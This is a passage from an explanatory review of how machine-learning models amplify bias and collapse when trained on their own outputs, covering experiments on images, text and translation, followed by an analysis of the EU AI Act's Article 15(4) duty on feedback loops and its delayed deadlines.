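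Because old data stay in the collection, the bias approaches this level slowly. With 80% model labels, the dataset has to grow 32-fold to halve the remaining distance. The limit is only useful if δ is small. For the model that calls every cyclist male, δ is 40 points and the formula gives a limit of 200 points of amplification, although only 40 are possible. If people stop adding labels, *m* is zero and the formula gives no limit.

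### Photographs, gender and toxic text

Taori and Hashimoto tested the procedure on three tasks. The first was to classify small pictures of animals and vehicles, half of which showed dogs. The dataset started with 50,000 pictures and grew by 5,000 in each of 90 rounds. The share of pictures the model classified as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points when models labelled 80% of the new pictures, and by 0.3 points when they labelled half. Accuracy improved in both cases because the dataset was growing.

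This classifier was stable even though it always gave its most likely answer, because a large network can fit its training data almost perfectly, including the odd labels. A model that gives each blurred cyclist the label of the most similar training picture makes no random choices, but since 60% of those pictures are labeled "male", about 60% of its answers will be "male" too. Some classifiers behave in much the same way. Taori and Hashimoto rely on a conjecture about when this happens, and the conjecture doesn't hold for every model.

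This did not hold in the second task, which was to name the activity in a photograph and the people and objects involved. For activities where 60% to 80% of the human labels were "female", about 70% overall, the first model already predicted "female" for 90% of the pictures. After 16 rounds, the figure was 97% when models supplied 80% of the new labels and 95% when they supplied half. For activities with mostly male labels, the female share of predictions fell below 10%. Most of the increase from 70% came from the first round of training, before any feedback. The feedback then removed much of the remaining variety in the predictions, even when people supplied half of the new labels.

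In the third task, the language model GPT-2 completed sentences taken from the web, some of them toxic. It wrote 80% of the new completions in each round. One version chose its words using a form of sampling, while the other used beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation.

| After 13 rounds | Sampling | Beam search |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic completions | 14.5%, unchanged | 14.5% to 11.5% |
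| Quotation marks per completion (a sign of repetitive text) | 0.4 to 0.6 | 2.5 to 5.7 |

Toxicity fell under beam search because the first model was already less toxic than the human text, at 14.5% compared with 23%, and feedback enlarged that difference. This is still amplification, though most people would welcome the result. The growth in quotation marks exceeded the theoretical limit. The researchers had estimated δ from the first model alone and had no guarantee that beam search would stay calibrated.

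They then trained the beam-search model for five times as long, so that it would overfit, or fit its training text too closely. The final number of quotation marks fell from 5.7 to 0.8, which supports the explanation. But overfitting is a poor solution, because the model became much worse at predicting new text, and 25% of its five-word sequences came straight from the training data, compared with 11% before.

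### Losing rare content

Sampling keeps a bias steady on average, but it can lose rare features by chance. Suppose 1% of a dataset is in an unusual dialect, and a model that copies these proportions perfectly writes 100 new texts. There is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that none of them is in the dialect. In that case, a model trained only on those texts has no examples of the dialect to learn from, and neither do later models trained only on its output.

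This is one cause of model collapse, in which generative models get worse over successive rounds of training on generated data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists three sources of accumulating error: finite samples (as in the dialect example), models that can't fully represent the data, and imperfect training. Rare content usually disappears first, and in severe cases the output becomes repetitive or meaningless.

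Bias amplification is different from the loss of rare content. Over many generations, models could describe more and more nurses as women while still writing varied, fluent text. They could also lose every rare dialect without changing the proportion of nurses they describe as women. The two processes overlap when the rare content belongs to a small group of people, because losing it is then a bias against that group.

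### Groups that disappear

Wyllie and colleagues studied both processes together. They used handwritten digits and street numbers, coloured to create two artificial groups, and two collections of face photographs. In one set of experiments, each classifier learned from labels that the previous classifier produced. Over 40 generations, accuracy on the coloured digits and street numbers fell by 10% to 15%, and the classifiers treated the two groups less equally. On one of the face collections, accuracy in predicting gender fell from 57% to the level of guessing within ten generations.

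In another set of experiments, each image generator also learned from pictures made by the one before. The generated digits came to resemble an 8, or all the digits laid on top of each other, and the street numbers came to resemble a 3. In one collection of faces, the minority gender group disappeared from the generated pictures in fewer than ten generations. In the other collection of faces, picture quality collapsed but the balance between groups survived. It was hard to predict from the original data which group or class would take over.

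A developer could easily miss this decline. When the researchers tested each classifier against labels from its predecessor, its accuracy was close to 100% and it seemed to treat the groups equally. The decline appeared only in tests on the original human data.

The researchers also tried curating the batches of examples used to train a model. For a batch of 100, their method draws 125 candidates and uses classifiers to estimate each one's class and group. With two classes and two groups there are four categories, so the target is 25 examples from each. If the pool contains only ten from one category, the method takes all ten and fills the other 15 places at random from the remaining candidates.

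Curation made treatment more equal in most of the experiments with chains of classifiers. When the generators were also learning from each other, curating their data usually worked better than curating the classifiers' data. But curation can only select from the pictures available. In the collection with seven racial categories, the first generator produced too few usable faces of people who were not white, and large differences remained. Choosing the same rare examples repeatedly may also expose them to more labelling errors.

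In the main experiments, each model learned only from the output of the one before it, with no real data after the first generation. Wyllie and colleagues describe this setup as a worst case. When half of the training data was real, the decline was much slower, although this left less for curation to improve.

### A model's own leanings

The bias that grows does not have to come from the training examples. Ren and colleagues explain this with iterated learning, a framework that psychologists developed to study how languages and customs change as each generation learns from the last. *Losing our Tail, Again* (2025) describes human experiments in which languages become more regular because people favour patterns that are simple and easy to learn.

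The theory treats a model as a learner that weighs possible rules against evidence:

probability of a rule after seeing the data ∝ fit to the data × prior probability.

A model's prior is its leaning towards some rules over others before it sees any examples. When the examples fit more than one rule, the prior determines which one the model adopts. The model then writes new examples that follow this rule, and the next model, which has the same prior, learns from them. Ren and colleagues proved that, under idealised conditions, the chain settles on a rule that the prior favours from among those allowed by any filter applied between generations.

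The researchers tested the theory with a puzzle in which language models worked out which objects turn on a light. Each model wrote new examples for the next one. To introduce a bias, they renamed one object "screen" and added an irrelevant instruction to turn off the screen after the experiment. They tested six strengths of this bias. When the evidence about the screen was weak, the models in five of the six chains came to rate it almost certain that the screen did not turn on the light. Strong evidence slowed or prevented this.

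These models learned from examples in their prompts, without retraining. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) extends the approach to models that are trained further. Each generation learned from 50,000 passages, far more than people see in such experiments. That much data should slow the growth of a bias but not stop it.

Political slant is a more realistic example. *Bias Amplification* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) trained GPT-2 on 1,518 American news articles, a third each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The model then rewrote the collection by continuing passages from each article, and the next generation was trained on the result. This process continued for ten generations, and a separate classifier measured the slant of the output.

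Before this training, the classifier already rated 46.8% of GPT-2's articles as right-leaning. After training on the balanced human articles, the share was 53.7%, and it rose to 67.6% by the sixth generation before levelling off. The human articles were balanced, so the slant must have come from the model or from the way it generated text. Wang and colleagues always generated text deterministically, the method Taori and Hashimoto found unstable. Sampling might have produced a smaller increase.

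Keeping a random 10% of the human-written articles in every round prevented the collapse in text quality and brought the right-leaning share down to 41.9% in the tenth generation. Keeping all earlier data gave a share of 42.7%. Both figures are above the 33% in the human-written articles.

In a second test, the researchers started with only centrist articles written by humans and again kept 10% of them. Text quality held up, but the centrist share of the output rose from 72.9% to 88.2%. They conclude that preventing collapse doesn't necessarily prevent bias amplification. That is probably right, but this test is weak evidence for it because the human articles were all centrist, so the rise brought the model's output closer to its human data.

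### Bias that grows before quality falls

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) looked for bias that appears before a model is visibly breaking down, when developers would not have that warning. They trained a small language model on 27,752 human-written biographies, spread evenly over 28 professions, and then repeatedly on biographies it had written. In one version of the experiment, the model wrote these by continuing the opening words of real biographies, and in the other, it wrote each one after seeing three real examples.

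One test measured how differently the model recognised the professions of men and women, with higher values meaning a larger gap. Another was a standard multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Training round | Gender gap, continued biographies | Test score | Gender gap, new biographies | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text only | 13.2 | 42% | 13.2 | 42% |
| 1 | 15.8 | 42% | 16.4 | 41% |
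| 2 | 15.4 | 40% | 18.8 | 39% |
| 3 | 15.9 | 36% | 15.6 | 29% |
| 4 | 20.4 | 34% | 13.9 | 27% |
| 5 | 19.4 | 32% | 13.5 | 25% |

The first round supports their claim, since the gap widened in both versions while the test score barely changed. Perplexity, a common measure of how well a model predicts text, improved in every round. But the researchers calculated it on the training text, which by then was the model's own output and increasingly easy to predict.

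When the model wrote new biographies, the gap later shrank almost to its original size. This is unlikely to be a recovery, because by then the model was scoring about 25%, the same as guessing among four options, and had also become worse at recognising professions. A gap between groups can close because a model has become inaccurate for every group. The experiment used one model with half a billion parameters, so the timing could be quite different in a large one.

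### Replacing old data or adding to it

Much of the disagreement about model collapse concerns what happens to old data. Some studies replace the training set with synthetic data in each generation. Others accumulate data, so the original human examples remain. As Turgeman and Tirer (2026) summarise in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, Shumailov and others found that replacement can make models deteriorate without limit, while Gerstgrasser and others found that the damage stays bounded under accumulation. *Context Collapse* (2026) proves the same contrast for linear regression, a simple method of fitting a line to data.

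Estimating an average shows why. Suppose the first model calculates the average of 100 real measurements, then generates 100 new ones around its estimate for the next model. Each batch adds a fresh random error. If every model uses only the latest batch, these errors add up, and after 100 rounds the variance of the estimate (its expected squared error) is 100 times what it was in the first round. If the models keep all the data, the second batch is only half of the total, the third is a third, and so on. Each new error therefore counts for less, and the variance after 100 rounds is

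1 + 1/2² + 1/3² + … + 1/100² ≈ 1.63

times the original. It never exceeds 1.65 times, however many rounds follow.

Researchers disagree about whether accumulation solves the problem. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites researchers who argue that it only delays collapse, and *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that it prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions. Part of the dispute is about what counts as collapse. In the averaging example, accumulation keeps the error from growing without limit, but the estimate never returns to the true value because nobody adds new real measurements.

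Turgeman and Tirer worked out how much new real data would be enough. Their models fit a bell-shaped distribution to a growing collection in which real and synthetic records are mixed and unmarked. The estimates converge on the truth exactly when

Σ (real share of the new batch) × (new batch's share of all data) = ∞.

If the batches are all the same size, the second factor is roughly 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and these fractions add up to infinity. They still do if each is multiplied by 0.01. So even 1% of real data in each batch is enough, and the share can shrink towards zero if it shrinks slowly enough.

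However, the estimate of the average improves at about the usual rate only when at least half of each batch is real, and more slowly when less is. In this model, an error already in the average halves when the collection has grown by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), where *r* is the real share. That means 4 times as much data when half is real, 32 times when a fifth is, and 2¹⁰⁰ times when 1% is, which is more data than anyone will ever have. Finding and removing synthetic records would therefore still help a great deal in practice.

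The proof also assumes that each model reproduces its data faithfully, as a sampling model does. Taori and Hashimoto kept all their old data and added new human labels in every round, and gender bias in their experiment still rose to 95% or more. Keeping old data protects well against losing rare content, but it doesn't correct a model that exaggerates whatever is most common.

### What filtering changes

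Developers can filter a model's output before training the next model on it, and this can change which way a bias moves. Ren and colleagues had GPT-3.5 invent acronyms from a starting set of 20, four of which were common words. When each generation imitated the last without a filter, about 94% of the acronyms ended up as common words, which the model seems biased toward. When only uncommon ones could pass to the next generation, 25% did.

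Filters also improve accuracy if they draw on outside information. In the puzzle about the light, one version of GPT-3.5 without a filter ended up with a rule that explained an average of 4.8 of the eight original examples. The average was 7.0 when the model checked its own rule against those examples, and 7.7 when a separate program checked it.

But a filter can let through other traits along with the one its designers chose. In a test with the language model Llama 2, another model ranked its answers by helpfulness, and Llama 2 learned from the ranking. Over repeated rounds, its answers became more helpful but also longer. Telling the ranking model to prefer concise answers slowed this growth in length with little loss of helpfulness, but a stronger instruction made the answers worse. Developers have to notice a bias before they can write an instruction against it, and Ren and colleagues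 acknowledge that some biases will stay hidden and grow.

People who post generated content also filter it by choosing what to share. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Alemohammad and others in which choosing the best generated images maintained quality over several generations. However, *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* cites evidence that biased selection can speed up the loss of variety. If people mostly share attractive pictures of familiar subjects, quality could hold steady while variety shrinks faster.

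Many experiments use small models, little or no new human data and no filter. These differences from commercial training help explain why laboratory models collapse while commercial ones have kept improving. Bias could still grow slowly, since a quality filter would probably let fluent but slanted text through.

### Machine translation on small Wikipedias

This kind of loop may already be forming in languages with few speakers. MIT Technology Review reported in 2025 that poor machine translations had filled some smaller Wikipedia language editions, and that later models may learn from them. If those models translate badly and people use them to write more articles, the errors could return to Wikipedia.

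Taori and Hashimoto's formula suggests why small languages would be more exposed. If volunteers write 100 articles a year in a small language and others paste in 400 machine translations, the limit on amplification is 500/100, or five times the error that one round of training adds. If a large language gained the same 400 translations alongside 100,000 human articles, the limit would be 1.004 times. The formula assumes the developer has no other text, which is closer to the truth for a small language than for English.

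The first link, from translation software to Wikipedia, is documented. The second, from those Wikipedia pages to a later model, is plausible because developers collect text from the web, but proving it for a particular model would require a record of its training data. The third, in which those pages make that model's translations measurably worse and the translations then end up on Wikipedia, remains a prediction.

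Taori and Hashimoto describe how, long before chatbots, researchers at Google worried that their translation system would learn from its own output online, so they began to watermark its translations to recognise them later. The watermark would not protect a competitor that collected the same pages but could not detect it. For a small language, it may be more practical to have fluent speakers check a sample of articles before anyone trains on them. Researchers could then train one model on the whole edition and another on the checked articles, and compare their translations.

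## The European Union's legal duty on feedback loops

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. One sentence in Article 15(4) explicitly addresses feedback loops, but it leaves out several of the loops that researchers have studied most. Companies will have to comply with this requirement from December 2027 at the earliest.

### What Article 15(4) requires

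The duty, set out on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, applies to high-risk AI systems that "continue to learn" after their release. It falls mainly on the provider, the company that develops a system and markets it or puts it into use under its own name. The provider must eliminate the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", or reduce it as far as possible. It must also address any such feedback loop with "appropriate mitigation measures".

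An earlier draft, quoted in *The Dangers of Computational Law and Cybersecurity* (2022), required only mitigation, which a provider could arguably have achieved by correcting skewed outputs afterwards. The final text also requires prevention, for example by keeping a model's own predictions out of its training labels.

The sentence sets no limit on how much bias may feed back. Loops with gains of 0.9 and 0.5 are both stable, but the first settles at a much higher level of bias. A provider that could easily have achieved the lower gain has arguably not reduced the risk "as far as possible". The duty also covers a loop that maintains an existing bias without increasing it.

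The duty applies only if the model keeps learning. If a lender uses a fixed model, a repaid loan still raises the borrower's credit score, which the model uses the next time that person applies. This is a feature loop, but the duty doesn't cover it because the model never changes.

### Which systems are high-risk

A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside safety assessment, or because its intended use appears in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe the Annex's list of uses as exhaustive. The table applies the text of these rules to the systems discussed so far and is not an official classification.

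| System | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Marking pupils' answers | Yes | Annex III covers evaluating learning outcomes |
| Credit scores for individuals | Yes | Annex III covers creditworthiness, but not that of companies |
| Ranking job applicants | Yes | Annex III covers recruitment |
| Hospital risk scores | Depends | Some are medical devices that need an outside assessment, and Annex III covers some decisions about public services and emergencies |
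| Film and video recommendations | Usually not | Entertainment is not one of the eight areas |
| General language models | Not by themselves | They have their own chapter, though a hiring product built on one can be high-risk |
| Crime forecasts for places | Probably not | The law enforcement uses in Annex III concern people and evidence |

A provider can't avoid high-risk status just by leaving the final decision to a person. According to the Commission's draft, human involvement doesn't change a system's intended purpose. Systems that perform narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, among others, can be exempt, but not if they profile people. Software that ranks job applicants therefore wouldn't avoid high-risk status just because recruiters choose whom to interview.

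### Predicting crimes by people and in places

The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists "individual criminal offence risk assessment or prediction" among the practices banned since February 2025. The ban, in Article 5(1)(d), applies only when a prediction that someone will commit a crime is based solely on profiling or on an assessment of personality traits. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts.

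Most place-based crime forecasting falls outside the ban because it predicts where a crime will happen, not who will commit it. It probably falls outside the high-risk category too, because Annex III doesn't list forecasting crime by area among its law enforcement uses. The listed uses are polygraphs, evaluating evidence, profiling people during investigations, and assessing a person's risk of offending, reoffending or becoming a victim.

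If this reading is right, Article 15(4) would not apply to software like PredPol, even though PredPol refitted its formula every day. This is a large gap, because crime mapping is the standard example of a feedback loop. The article could apply if a map used information about named people. A system that marked a house as dangerous because of a resident's criminal record would come close to assessing the resident.

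### Related duties

*It's complicated* (2025), a legal analysis of the AI Act's rules on discrimination, contrasts Article 15(4), which regulates a system's output, with Article 10, which regulates the data that go into it. Article 10 requires providers to examine their training, validation and test data for harmful biases, especially where outputs influence later inputs, and to take measures against them. It applies to high-risk systems whether or not they keep learning.

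Article 14 requires providers to design systems so that people can oversee them and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Experiments by Vicente and Matute suggest that awareness may not be enough, since people who had noticed an AI's mistakes still repeated some of them.

Article 72 requires providers to monitor their systems after release. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) notes that providers must actively collect and analyse relevant data throughout a system's lifetime. This duty suits feedback loops because testing before release can't show how people's responses will change the data.

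To detect a bias against an ethnic group, a company usually needs to know which people belong to it. Providers of high-risk systems were already allowed to use such sensitive data for this purpose. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, extended that permission to deployers, the Act's term for organisations that use those systems. The new Article 4a gives outputs that influence later inputs as a particular reason to check for bias, but it doesn't require deployers to do so.

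The conditions on using sensitive data could make a slow feedback loop hard to track. A company must delete the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends. It then can't check whether the bias has returned unless it has kept summary figures or collects the data again. Other parties may not have access to the data either, so an employer couldn't send applicants' ethnicity to its software vendor, even if only the vendor could retrain the model.

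### The new dates

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amending law, often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It did not change the wording of Article 15.

If a provider lawfully put a system on the market before the relevant date, the duties apply only once the system's design changes significantly. Until then, the provider can keep selling new copies of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed, but a hiring tool first sold to private employers in November 2027 could stay on sale indefinitely without meeting Article 15(4).

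The amending law doesn't specify whether learning from new data counts as a change of design. If such learning doesn't count, a tool that updates itself could keep its exemption while its behaviour changed, even though the sentence on feedback loops is specifically about such tools.

In July 2025 the heads of dozens of large European firms, including Airbus, had called in an open letter for a two-year pause, arguing that the rules were unclear and overlapping. The legislators accepted part of this argument. The amending law's preamble lists late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities as reasons for the delay. According to the preamble, keeping the original date would also have raised costs significantly. Digital rights groups such as EDRi opposed the changes, arguing that they weakened people's protection against systems already in use.

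The companies had a good argument about standards, because the phrase "as far as possible" gives engineers little guidance. But a 16-month delay lets existing feedback loops keep running. Suppose a lender retrains its model every month, each round adds one point of new bias, and the gain is 0.9. A bias that started at zero would reach 8.1 points by the end of the delay and eventually level off at 10. The exemption for older systems may matter more than the delay, because it has no end date for private companies.

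### How a provider could show compliance

A provider that follows a harmonised standard, a technical standard the EU has officially recognised, is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since produced one such standard for providers of AI systems, on quality management. The others are still in development, so providers have no harmonised standard for feedback loops.

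Official guidance is also incomplete. The Commission's May 2026 draft covers only which systems are high-risk, and Digital Watch's *EU publishes draft guidance on high-risk AI classification under AI Act* reports that guidance on the duties would come later. The amending law requires the Commission to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, three months before the first duties apply.

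*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the AI Act's documentation rules into questions for providers of hiring tools, such as how monitoring results reach the provider's risk management and how the provider uses feedback from employers. These questions would help a provider find out who holds the relevant information, but they don't specify how to measure a feedback loop.

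*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) proposes a more technical check for AI agents that assess credit and revise their own procedures. An automated gate tests each proposed change on held-out cases and records its decision. The gate let through no harmful changes in the paper's experiment, though the paper calls this a weak test. Such a gate can stop a new version that does worse on known cases, but if those cases include only borrowers the lender approved, it can't detect that the lender is wrongly rejecting other applicants.

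Accuracy tests have a similar limit. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) interprets robustness as resilience against disruptions to performance, but a feedback loop can operate without disrupting performance. In the lending example based on Perdomo and colleagues' theory, the stable model was perfectly accurate even though its predictions had widened the gap between the groups. Better evidence would come from cases the system did not influence, such as loans approved at random.

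### Three test cases

The duty doesn't apply yet, so no court or regulator has had to decide what "continue to learn" means. The answers for the three cases below are therefore based on an analysis of the wording.

Suppose a bank's credit model updates itself every night using the latest repayments. Article 15(4) clearly applies, unless the model is exempt as an older system. Not every update needs a new conformity assessment, the formal check that a system meets the Act's requirements. *Update Opacity* (2026) explains that changes don't count as substantial modifications if the provider planned them and documented them in the initial assessment. Before release, the provider therefore has to consider what months of updates might do, because testing only the first version would not be enough.

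A vendor might sell a hiring model that doesn't change while in use, but replace it each January with one trained on the past year's hires. The duty on feedback loops in Article 15(4) may still apply. The vendor could argue that each model stops learning before release and that its replacement is a new system. A regulator could reply that the provision refers to systems, not models, and doesn't set a minimum frequency for learning. If customers keep the same product under the same contract, the product has arguably continued to learn.

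The regulator's reading fits the rule's purpose better, because yearly updates can also sustain a loop. In the hospital simulation by Adam and colleagues, feedback made a model updated every year perform worse than one that was never updated. The vendor's reading would also let providers avoid the duty by saving up their updates. The vendor would still have to check each new training set under Article 10, and an unplanned replacement that affected compliance would require a new conformity assessment.

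In the third case, a school uses a fixed model to mark answers, and its teachers gradually adopt the model's bias in their own marking. The system doesn't learn, so the feedback sentence does not apply, even though experiments by Glickman and Sharot suggest people can pick up a bias this way. If another company later trained a high-risk system on the teachers' marks, Article 10 would require the company to examine those marks for bias.

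Other duties may cover part of the problem in the meantime. Another sentence in Article 15(4) requires all high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from their interaction with people. A regulator might apply this requirement to the teachers' errors, but the wording more naturally refers to errors in how the system works.

Some deployers, including public bodies, must also assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they use it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that these deployers must update the assessment if relevant elements change during use, and that the Commission is consulting on a draft template until January 2027. A school would first have to notice that its teachers' marking had changed, for instance by having them mark some answers with known scores.

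### Bias in people and institutions

*Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz and colleagues, 2022), published by the US standards agency NIST, divides bias into three types: systemic bias, which comes from the practices of institutions and society; statistical and computational bias, which comes from data and models; and human bias, which comes from how people think and make decisions. In the school example, an organisation using this approach would examine the teachers' judgement and the school's rules for using marks as well as the model, whether or not the model kept learning.

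But the publication is voluntary guidance, so a company can ignore it without breaking any law. NIST included the same three categories in its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, which is also voluntary. In July 2025 the White House, in its AI Action Plan, told NIST to remove the framework's references to diversity, equity and inclusion.
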